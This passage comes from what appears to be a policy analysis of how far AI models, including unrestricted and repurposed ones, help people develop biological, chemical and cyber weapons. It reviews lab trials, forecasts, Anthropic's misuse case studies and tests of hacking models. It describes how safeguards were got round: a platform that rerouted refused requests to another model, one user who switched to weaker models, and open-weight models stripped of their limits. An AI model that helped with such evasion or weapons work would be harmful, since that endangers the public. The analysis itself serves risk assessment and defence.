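Cyber weapons are the clearest exception. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site, is widely thought to be the work of the United States and Israel. Building it took expert programmers and detailed knowledge of the target, but copying and sending it required no rare material. With software, a model can also do more than give advice, because it can write a program, run it and try again if it fails. The smaller version of GLM-5.3 that built the Chrome attack did work that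 once required a skilled specialist. Such skill is now less scarce, though a state may still have better intelligence about a well-protected target.

### What advice can change

An AI model that gave good advice could reduce several of the old obstacles to making biological and chemical weapons. It could find and explain the relevant science, point out gaps in a plan and explain specialists' work to one another. It could also replace some members of a team, because a single model contains some knowledge of nearly every discipline. It would not withhold bad news as a frightened subordinate might, though a leader like Aum's could still ignore the news.

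An unrestricted model might help most with secrecy. Earlier groups had to choose between consulting more people, any of whom might talk, and working alone without help. Kempkey and colleagues observe that AI combines much of the flexibility of human guidance with the security of working alone. A model that runs on the user's own machines, with no outside monitoring, comes closest to offering both advantages. Such a model would be useful even if its advice were no better than a human expert's.

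The remaining obstacles are mostly physical. Someone still has to obtain materials and equipment, practise the work, survive any mistakes and find out whether the result works. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to make attacks more frequent and more likely to succeed, but because of these obstacles they are less sure that it will make them deadlier.

Better advice at some stages can still make a considerable difference. Suppose a project has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, and fails if any one of them fails. Its overall chance is

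0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3%

If a model raises the chance to 90% at two stages and does nothing for the other three, the result is

0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.5<sup>3</sup> ≈ 10%

The project would still probably fail, but its chance of success would have more than tripled. These numbers are invented, and real stages are not independent. But if one stage is impossible, as producing enough enriched uranium is for almost any private group, the overall chance stays at zero no matter how good the advice is.

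The effect also depends on which stages a group can already manage. Someone working in a spare room might get excellent advice and still lack the staff and equipment to use it. A biotechnology company already has trained staff, laboratories and regular suppliers, so knowledge may be a much larger part of what it still lacks.

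## How much does an unrestricted model help a beginner in biology?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI models running without safety classifiers made no clear difference to whether beginners finished a demanding series of biology tasks, though those with the models tended to get further. On written biology problems, models helped beginners a great deal. Both results come from models released by summer 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial using newer models.

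### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to science.

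A statistician from outside the team randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all running without safety classifiers. The models may have kept some trained refusals, but the tasks were harmless and so unlikely to trigger them. The second group's computers blocked AI tools.

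The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring an RNA sample. The middle three made up the core sequence, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic code. The researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease and kept the tasks unconnected so that finishing them all produced nothing dangerous.

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but received no training except in safety. The researchers told them the goal of each task, and they had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

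Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome before they knew it: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Almost all of them expected more uplift than there was. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate predictions.

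| Finishing the core sequence | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### What the result rules out

The usual way to compare two such groups is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with models divided by the rate without:

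(4 ÷ 77) / (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean no effect. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half, so the trial is no evidence that models made beginners less likely to succeed. If two more people in the model group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

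All the forecasts and the planning assumption in the table imply ratios between about 1.3 and 2.3, which lie inside the interval. The data are therefore consistent with the experts' belief that models might double a beginner's chances, but they contradict the experts' forecasts of how many beginners would succeed. Four successes out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, using the method Hong and colleagues chose for single percentages. That whole range is well below the median forecaster's 27% and somewhat below the superforecasters' 16%.

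A true rise from 4% to 10% would fit all these numbers. That might be a minor improvement for an ordinary training course, but it would be serious if the people wanted to cause an epidemic.

The trial was too small to detect such a rise reliably. Its 150 participants would have been enough if as many people had finished as the planners assumed, but far fewer did. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect, which is about right.

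Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that people with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind at 1.42 times the rate of people without it (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. For the core sequence the estimate was 1.32, which would mean one or two extra people finishing in a group of 77. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive.

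### Where the models helped and where they misled

The clearest benefit was in growing cells. About 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (P = 0.059), and they did so roughly six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the model group and 62.5% of the others succeeded (P = 0.025). That comparison leaves out the people who gave up, and it is one of several that the researchers made without adjusting for their number. Still, the advantage in this practical skill looks real.

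Models also helped people get started and keep going. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the group without models completed every step except the final one of the DNA task. Getting further could matter a good deal to someone with more time than the trial's 156 hours, or about four working weeks. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, spent about six years on its biological programme. But extra time would also help people without models.

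The models misled people most on the DNA task. The first part of the task requires no manual skill, because the participant works out on a computer which of the supplied pieces of DNA to join and how. The models often gave wrong answers on this part, even though it is where a model should be most useful.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, went back to the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used the wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did.

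On the original count, 56 people started correctly and 12 of them (21%) succeeded at the bench. The new count reduces the correct starts to 29, which raises the success rate to 41%. Bad advice accounts for some failures that had looked like clumsiness or inexperience. If all 60 people had started correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who spotted the right answer may also have been more careful at the bench.

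Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models lost some faith in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells or a steady hand look like.

Poor use of the models might explain part of this. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph is an obvious way to find out why an experiment failed. However, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use might not have changed the result.

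### How beginners do on written problems

Much of the earlier alarm came from written tests on which models had begun to beat specialists. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virus research that Götting and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the expert virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

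The scores are low partly because of the format. The test-taker must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

A model that scores well on such a test may still be of little use to a beginner. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study for SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with data and tests. They gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, the longest allowing up to 13 hours. Beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the sets,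 and beginners with models beat the experts on three.

The evidence for this striking result is weaker than it first appears. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with science backgrounds and some programming experience, did the long coding tasks, usually one each. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so some of the beginners' advantage may have come from having more time. A few participants also found questions from two of the public tests online, and the researchers stopped using one of those tests early.

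*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives the accuracy behind the headline figure of 4.16 as 5% without models and 17% with them. At 17%, a beginner would still be wrong about five times in six. The ratio of the two accuracies is only 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment. Another of the post's criticisms is that the one task set that really tested skills with both peaceful and harmful uses gave the noisiest results. These criticisms limit what one can conclude about danger, but the improvement is still too large and too consistent to be chance.

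### Why the two studies disagree

The interval for the written tasks starts at 2.63, and the interval for the laboratory sequence ends at 2.62. The studies used different measures, so the closeness of these two numbers has no special meaning, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies' results.

Most of the difference between the written-test and laboratory results probably comes from what counted as success. A beginner can hand in the model's answer on a written test, but in the laboratory someone still has to carry it out over several days with living material, notice when it is going wrong and start again.

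The laboratory trial also required success at three tasks together, so the hardest task limited how many people could succeed overall. Only 12 of the 77 people in the model group completed the DNA task, so no more than 12 could finish the core sequence, however well the others grew their cells. A model could therefore be quite useful at one stage and barely change the main result. The written study did not have this limit because each answer counted separately.

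Hong and colleagues also suggest that beginners may not notice a model's mistakes, while an expert can discard a wrong suggestion or ask a sharper question. In the written study, models working alone often scored higher than beginners using the same models, so the beginners were presumably ignoring good answers or asking for the wrong things. A beginner who learned to use a model better could gain more than either study found.

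Finally, both studies base important results on very few people. The laboratory result depends on nine people who finished, and the comparison with experts depends on ten people who answered questions.

### Trials of planning, and a worst case

Anthropic has run several tests of planning, which falls between written tests and laboratory work. In early 2025, beginners who used its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model wrote somewhat better plans for obtaining a biological weapon than beginners who didn't, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

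The effect was bigger with Claude Opus 4, which came out that May. According to the model's system card, people using the internet alone averaged 25% on their plans, and people using the model without safeguards averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Zhang and colleagues note that the trials had only around eight to ten participants, and that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter protections.

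Anthropic ran another planning trial for Mythos Preview in 2026, this time with PhD-level biologists. They did much better with the model than without it, but no plan was judged fully workable, and the result provides little evidence about how much the model would help beginners.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported a result similar to the Opus 4 result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Non-experts with models were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. Across these studies, models in 2025 fairly consistently helped beginners much more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

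Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as someone determined to misuse the model might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) tested this version directly rather than testing people who used it. The model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology, it was perhaps slightly better than the best open-weight models already available.

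The comparison is reassuring in one respect. OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, and o3 was among the models in the Active Site trial, which together gave beginners no clear advantage in finishing the core sequence. But OpenAI used computer-based tests, decided for itself how hard to push the model, and had an interest in being able to release it. The comparison also covers only one model at one date, and developers have since published much stronger ones, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

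### What newer models change

By December 2026 the models in the laboratory trial were more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, which matters for beginners because they write many of them. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial to show more uplift, and this seems likely, at least for the DNA task.

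Parry and colleagues' forecasters were more cautious: after learning the 2025 results, they expected 7% of a group using a model to finish the core sequence in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. If wrong advice stopped about half of the people who got as far as asking for materials, correcting it could noticeably raise the final success rate even if no one became more skilful.

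Developers' own assessments now suggest a much larger effect than the modest one measured in 2025. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the underlying model able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known kind of weapon, though not to replace rare experts. This is a judgment about risk, not a count of beginners who succeeded in a laboratory, and a careful company may prefer to err on the high side.

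The most relevant outside test of a current model is probably the one in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable, but its results compared with earlier models were mixed, with no clear jump in biological ability. But many of the older tests are now too easy to show differences between the best models, so similar scores may hide some improvement.

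Newer tests try to get closer to real work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which the model had to carry out a simulated laboratory project by itself, using harmless organisms. In another, it had to predict the results of unpublished academic experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model specialised in biology, covers troubleshooting, laboratory protocols and predictions of how proteins behave. All of these tests measure what a model can do without a beginner involved. That may soon be the more important question, if machines take over the laboratory work, but it doesn't settle how much the model would help a beginner do that work.

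Only another laboratory trial could do that, and such trials are slow. One of the senior researchers, writing for METR (2026), reports that the first took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers launched four leading models during it. The researcher thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, and proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting the results of the quicker written tests correctly.

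That schedule would suit closed models, whose developers can tighten the safeguards if a trial turns out badly. METR acknowledges that the schedule doesn't work for a release that can't be reversed. Open-weight models follow the best closed ones closely, so models roughly as capable as those in the 2025 trial can probably already be downloaded and stripped of their safeguards. A trial of today's best closed models would give some warning of what people could download in 2027.

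### The case for doubt, and the replies

Sceptics argue first that the information is already public, so a model offers little that a search engine doesn't. In 2024, RAND researchers had teams plan biological attacks with and without the models of the time and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That year, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They judged much of the research speculative or weak in method and saw no immediate risk from the models then available.

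The Active Site trial partly supports this view, since people with only the internet finished the core sequence about as often as people with models. The later written and planning trials do not support it, because everyone in them had the same internet access and those with models still did much better. Public information is of limited use to someone who can't find the relevant part, understand it or tell whether it applies, and a model evidently helps with that.

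Second, hands-on skill is scarce, and a model can't supply it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the premise that a lack of skill stops untrained people more often than a lack of knowledge does. Employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular small protein. The group with a model did slightly better, but with about ten participants the difference could easily have been luck.

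Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too heavily on this barrier. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, including their colleagues', to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. SecureBio also took part in the written-task study and the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, so the three sources are not independent. Experienced scientists may also have forgotten how hard they once found the basics.

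The trial's results partly support each side. Of the people without models, 55% managed to grow cells using only the internet, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Growing cells had been considered a good example of tacit knowledge because it depends on cleanliness and on recognising by eye when cells are unwell. But the sequence as a whole was much harder than expected. The need for skill seems to be a weak barrier at some stages and a strong one at others, and an attacker has to complete every stage.

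Nine of the 153 people finished the core sequence within 156 hours and without a teacher, and five of those nine had no model. An average success rate is a poor guide to the danger from a rare person who is unusually able or persistent, and that person may not need AI at all. But all nine had a working laboratory, suitable materials and simplified tasks, and they did not have to join the stages together. METR's researcher says it is not yet clear whether trials like this overstate or understate how much a model would help someone in the real world.

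Parry and colleagues used forecasts to relate the trial's results to the risk of a major outbreak. Before seeing the results, their forecasters put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%, counting laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Afterward they lowered it to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% without. A fivefold effect in the laboratory would therefore only about double their estimate from before the trial. These forecasts are opinions, and the forecasters had already misjudged the trial's results.

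### What taking off the limits adds

These trials all compared people who had access to a model with people who didn't, and none tested an unrestricted model against an ordinary one. Removing the limits can add at most the help that they would otherwise have blocked.

In mid-2025, removing a model's safeguards seems to have given beginners little extra help. In the written study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. Someone who could already get such answers from an ordinary chatbot had little to gain from an unrestricted model, except privacy and perhaps the most dangerous details.

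Developers have tightened the limits considerably since then, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier. In a SecureBio test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request with its full safeguards on. An early version without classifiers rarely refused the same requests, so the classifiers evidently blocked requests that the model's trained refusals did not. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them.

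An unrestricted model gives a beginner a bigger advantage now than it did during the trial, because models contain more knowledge and the ordinary versions withhold more of it.

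## What could a skilled team or a company do with a repurposed model?

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug company in North Carolina, turned its own software from finding medicines to finding poisons in less than a day. It ran the experiment, which its scientists published in 2022, because a Swiss government laboratory had invited it to a conference on new technology and the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. The laboratory asked the company to discuss how someone could misuse AI built for drug discovery. The scientists had worked with such software for decades and had never considered its misuse.

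The company's model proposes new molecules and scores them, normally giving lower scores to those it predicts will be toxic. The scientists reversed this rule so that predicted toxicity raised the score. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met the target score, including several known chemical weapons and many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, by Ekins, reproduces the first page of the paper he wrote about the work with Fabio Urbina and two other colleagues.

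The change required little computing power and was easy to hide. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the model ran on a 2015 Mac, and Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". The only safety limit was a scoring rule that the company controlled. The company didn't need outside approval to change it, and nobody else would have known if the scientists had kept quiet. Similar open-source software was also available for free, so another group would not have needed the company's program.

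The experiment is much weaker evidence about weapons. The scientists didn't narrow down the list or make any of the molecules. The toxicity figures were a statistical model's estimates, and a molecule with a high score may be unstable or impossible to make. If one in every 100 were as toxic as predicted, the list would contain 400 poisons, but a team would have to make and test about 100 candidates to find each one.

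Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapon development. Both may be right, but a shortage of poisons was probably never the main obstacle. Aum Shinrikyo used a nerve agent that chemists had known for more than 50 years, but the cult failed to make it in bulk.

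The researchers also worried about who might make such molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes their warning that companies making chemicals to order faced "few if any checks" on new and extremely toxic agents. The journal's editors and reviewers removed details that the researchers had left in. Ekins has since asked whether the paper should have been published, though it led to briefings for the White House and other government bodies.

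### Five research projects that used Claude

The drug company's scientists were running a demonstration, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for real research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names and countries and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

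| Subject of the research | What Claude helped with | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus, including how well it spreads | Later editing of the research papers | Blocked the original requests |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application | Did not block it |
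| Venom molecules, as possible medicines | A catalogue and a design program | Let most of it through |
| Redesigning toxins, mostly described as medical work | Computer design and progress reports | Let most of it through |

The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application named civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developers had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

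Blocking therefore kept Claude out of the most worrying part of the project but did not stop it. Anthropic later found Claude editing research documents from the same work, which suggests the research had gone beyond a proposal. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic did not say which other model received the refused requests or whether it answered them.

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks and probably had access to samples of the virus. Anthropic's stronger models blocked requests on the subject, so the researcher used two older, weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help. That seems plausible for those models, though the company was assessing its own product.

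The newer Opus 5 model wrote the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The project proposed weakening the virus by removing a gene, and Anthropic's classifier let it through. The two toxin projects also went largely unhindered. Anthropic says this was intentional, because it built the classifier on those models to keep beginners away from known weapons, not to judge new research by professionals.

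The New York Times headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* overstates what the safeguards did. In three of the five cases, Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after Claude had done much of the work. The company now argues that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

Experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the report before publication, told the newspaper that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. He said that all the pathogens were existing public health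 threats and that the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. The scientists hid who they were, and one asked Claude to keep the description of a toxin vague in progress reports. Both might indicate secret weapons work. But the scientists also had an ordinary reason to hide, since Anthropic does not serve their countries and they may simply have wanted the best tool available. Even interviews might not settle the matter because, as Anthropic points out, most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Biopreparat programme believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

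The five projects show that people with training and laboratories find these models useful enough to go to considerable trouble for them. But at least four of the projects had some connection to a state, so they are not examples of a private group matching a state. In a separate search covering 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, though most of these efforts were ordinary civilian science. Anthropic could describe the five projects only because it had records to examine, and a team using a stripped model on its own machines would leave it no such records.

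### How much models help experts

Researchers have measured uplift to experts less often than uplift to beginners. Experts are scarce and expensive. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of how much they gain. In the existing trials, experts write plans and protocols.

In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the model raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but one would expect the biologists to gain more if experts are better at asking questions and spotting bad answers.

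In 2026, Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhD-level training but no weapons expertise. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the model's system card, reports that participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes in a virology protocol, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using the still older Opus 4.5. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the Opus 4.5 group made fewer mistakes than the Opus 4.6 group. No participant produced a complete protocol.

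An average of 4.3 fatal mistakes sounds reassuring, but what matters is how often someone makes none. If mistakes occurred independently, with an average of *m* per protocol, the chance of a protocol with none would be *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>:

*e*<sup>−6.6</sup> ≈ 0.14%, and *e*<sup>−4.3</sup> ≈ 1.4%

The better model would make a flawless protocol ten times as likely, but the chance would still be very small. Real mistakes are not independent, because a good scientist makes fewer of every kind, so the best participant's chance would be higher than the one calculated from the average. The chance could also rise quickly as the average number of mistakes fell. At an average of one mistake, more than a third of protocols would have none.

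Mythos Preview was weakest at judgement. According to *CB Threat Models*, from the same set of notes, it tended to prefer complicated experiments to practical ones and could not tell workable plans from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. A scientist with ten years at the bench could correct many of these faults, but a beginner would have trouble doing so, which is another reason to expect skilled people to gain more from the same model.

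On narrower tasks, models have caught up with specialists. In a computer-based test from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, Mythos Preview's average result beat those of three-quarters of a group of leading American specialists. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their biological filters off. The models outscored every human expert on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but results were less conclusive on tasks the models had to carry out by themselves.

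Anthropic's judgement of its models has become less reassuring with each generation. In its system card for Mythos 5, the company placed the model below its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and might give a malicious user abilities they could not find elsewhere. In September it judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 still could not do the job of a rare expert. It considers such expertise the limiting factor for new weapons.

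The evidence for that last judgement is thin. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, reports that Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this higher threshold in May. The reviewers asked for new tests, larger trials with people and independent assessments of the risk. Their request seems reasonable, since a test on which one model scores close to the maximum gives little warning of what the next model can do.

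The threshold concerns whether a model can stand in for a rare expert, so it also leaves out an important case, that of a biotechnology company that already employs one. Such a company would need help with the subjects its expert doesn't know, and current models provide that fairly well.

### Models that design biology, and machines that test it

A skilled team could also use models built only for biology. Many of these are trained on DNA, proteins or chemical structures. They don't hold conversations, and they produce a design or prediction without any step where they would refuse.

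Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times in August that scientists at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in Palo Alto, had used AI to create new kinds of viruses for the first time. The viruses infect only bacteria. Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* that the models generated about 700,000 designs based on one well-known virus. The researchers selected 285, made the DNA and tested it in bacteria. Sixteen worked, and some attacked the bacteria more effectively than the natural virus.

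That is a success rate of about one in 18, so the designs would have been useless without testing, but an ordinary laboratory could test enough of them to find the ones that worked. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* notes that the technique might lead to treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections and that some scientists fear misuse.

The step from this to a weapon is large. The Arc team worked on a small virus that biologists have studied for decades, and the developers had left viruses that infect people out of the model's training data. The team could also test hundreds of designs quickly and safely because the hosts were bacteria in a dish. Nobody can test a human virus on people that way, and results in cells or animals are an uncertain guide, so a programme trying to design a new human pathogen would have to guess at its most important property.

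*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a warning from researchers at six universities, including Johns Hopkins and Stanford, that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. The researchers listed forecasting how pathogens evolve and designing viral genomes among the abilities open to misuse. Someone who repurposes one of these models may have no safety limit to remove, whereas the drug company had to reverse a scoring rule.

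Automated laboratories help with the slow part of the work, testing whether a design does what the model predicted. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had made a routine procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, carried out the experiments and gave the model the results. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a more automated setup. GPT-5 planned more than 36,000 reactions and Ginkgo's largely robotic laboratory ran them, though people still prepared and loaded the ingredients. The cost of producing a protein fell by 40%.

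Both experiments were harmless, and they suited automation because the machines could measure success quickly and repeat the work cheaply. A company could apply the same approach to a drug, or to something more harmful, as long as the material was safe to handle and the result easy to measure. Work with dangerous organisms meets neither condition well. It needs containment, and the operators of a commercial laboratory might ask what a customer was making.

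### Which staff a model could replace

Many people in national weapons programmes spent their time reading, calculating, writing and ordering supplies, and AI can now do much of that work.

| Work in a national programme | What AI can take over | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading research and planning | Most of it | Reject the plans that won't work |
| Design and data analysis | Much of it | Check the designs by experiment |
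| Routine laboratory work | Some, where machines are available | Prepare materials, fix equipment, notice the unexpected |
| Buying supplies | Finding suppliers and writing the paperwork | Pass as a real customer and take delivery |
| Production and field testing | Calculations and some fault-finding | Nearly all of it |

A model can also help with procurement paperwork, which is easy to overlook. In another of Anthropic's cases, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to seek goods with both civilian and military uses, including sensors and solar cells. Claude and some automated browser tools did most of the administrative work, comparing prices and suppliers for about 40 items per tender. Briefings to the manager's director openly described the effort as a way around European trade controls. The case did not involve biology, but every weapons programme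 has to buy things. Anthropic found the activity hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary business.

A model would help less with laboratory work, because it can't give a team the years of practice with one organism that Bruce Ivins had with anthrax. It would help still less with production, since the American and Soviet programmes struggled to repeat even their own processes at a new site.

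A company could hide such work more easily than a small group in a spare room. Its orders for laboratory supplies would look normal, and most of its staff could work on parts of a project without knowing its purpose, as they did at Biopreparat. But a company can't watch and confine its scientists as the Soviet state did. Its employees go home at night, change jobs and talk to former colleagues. If AI allows a company to do the work with ten people instead of 100, the work becomes much easier to keep secret, and that may matter more than any improvement in the science.

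### When software is enough

Cyber weapons avoid most of these difficulties because a model can write, test and use them entirely on computers. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, gives some idea of what anyone with enough rented hardware can now do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests from a joint evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

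The first test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, had reached step 11, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work.

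Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best American models completed it in six and seven. The evaluators ran the American models with their outer safeguards off, so the comparison shows what an unrestricted version could do, not what customers get. Kimi K3 did not need this change because its own safeguards never stopped it from attempting the attacks.

In the second test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious result was running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never did. This limit may not have lasted long for open-weight models. A month later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, and a smaller version of it built the Chrome attack in Anthropic's test. The two tests used different flaws and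 methods, so they do not measure the gap precisely.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had told it to and given it a way in. A well-run bank or ministry would be much harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no defenders, no alarms with any consequence, and a route that its designers had included for an attacker to find.

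One success in ten is more useful to a criminal than it sounds, because software can try again at almost no cost. If each of ten similar networks gave the model an independent 10% chance, the chance of getting into at least one would be

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 65%

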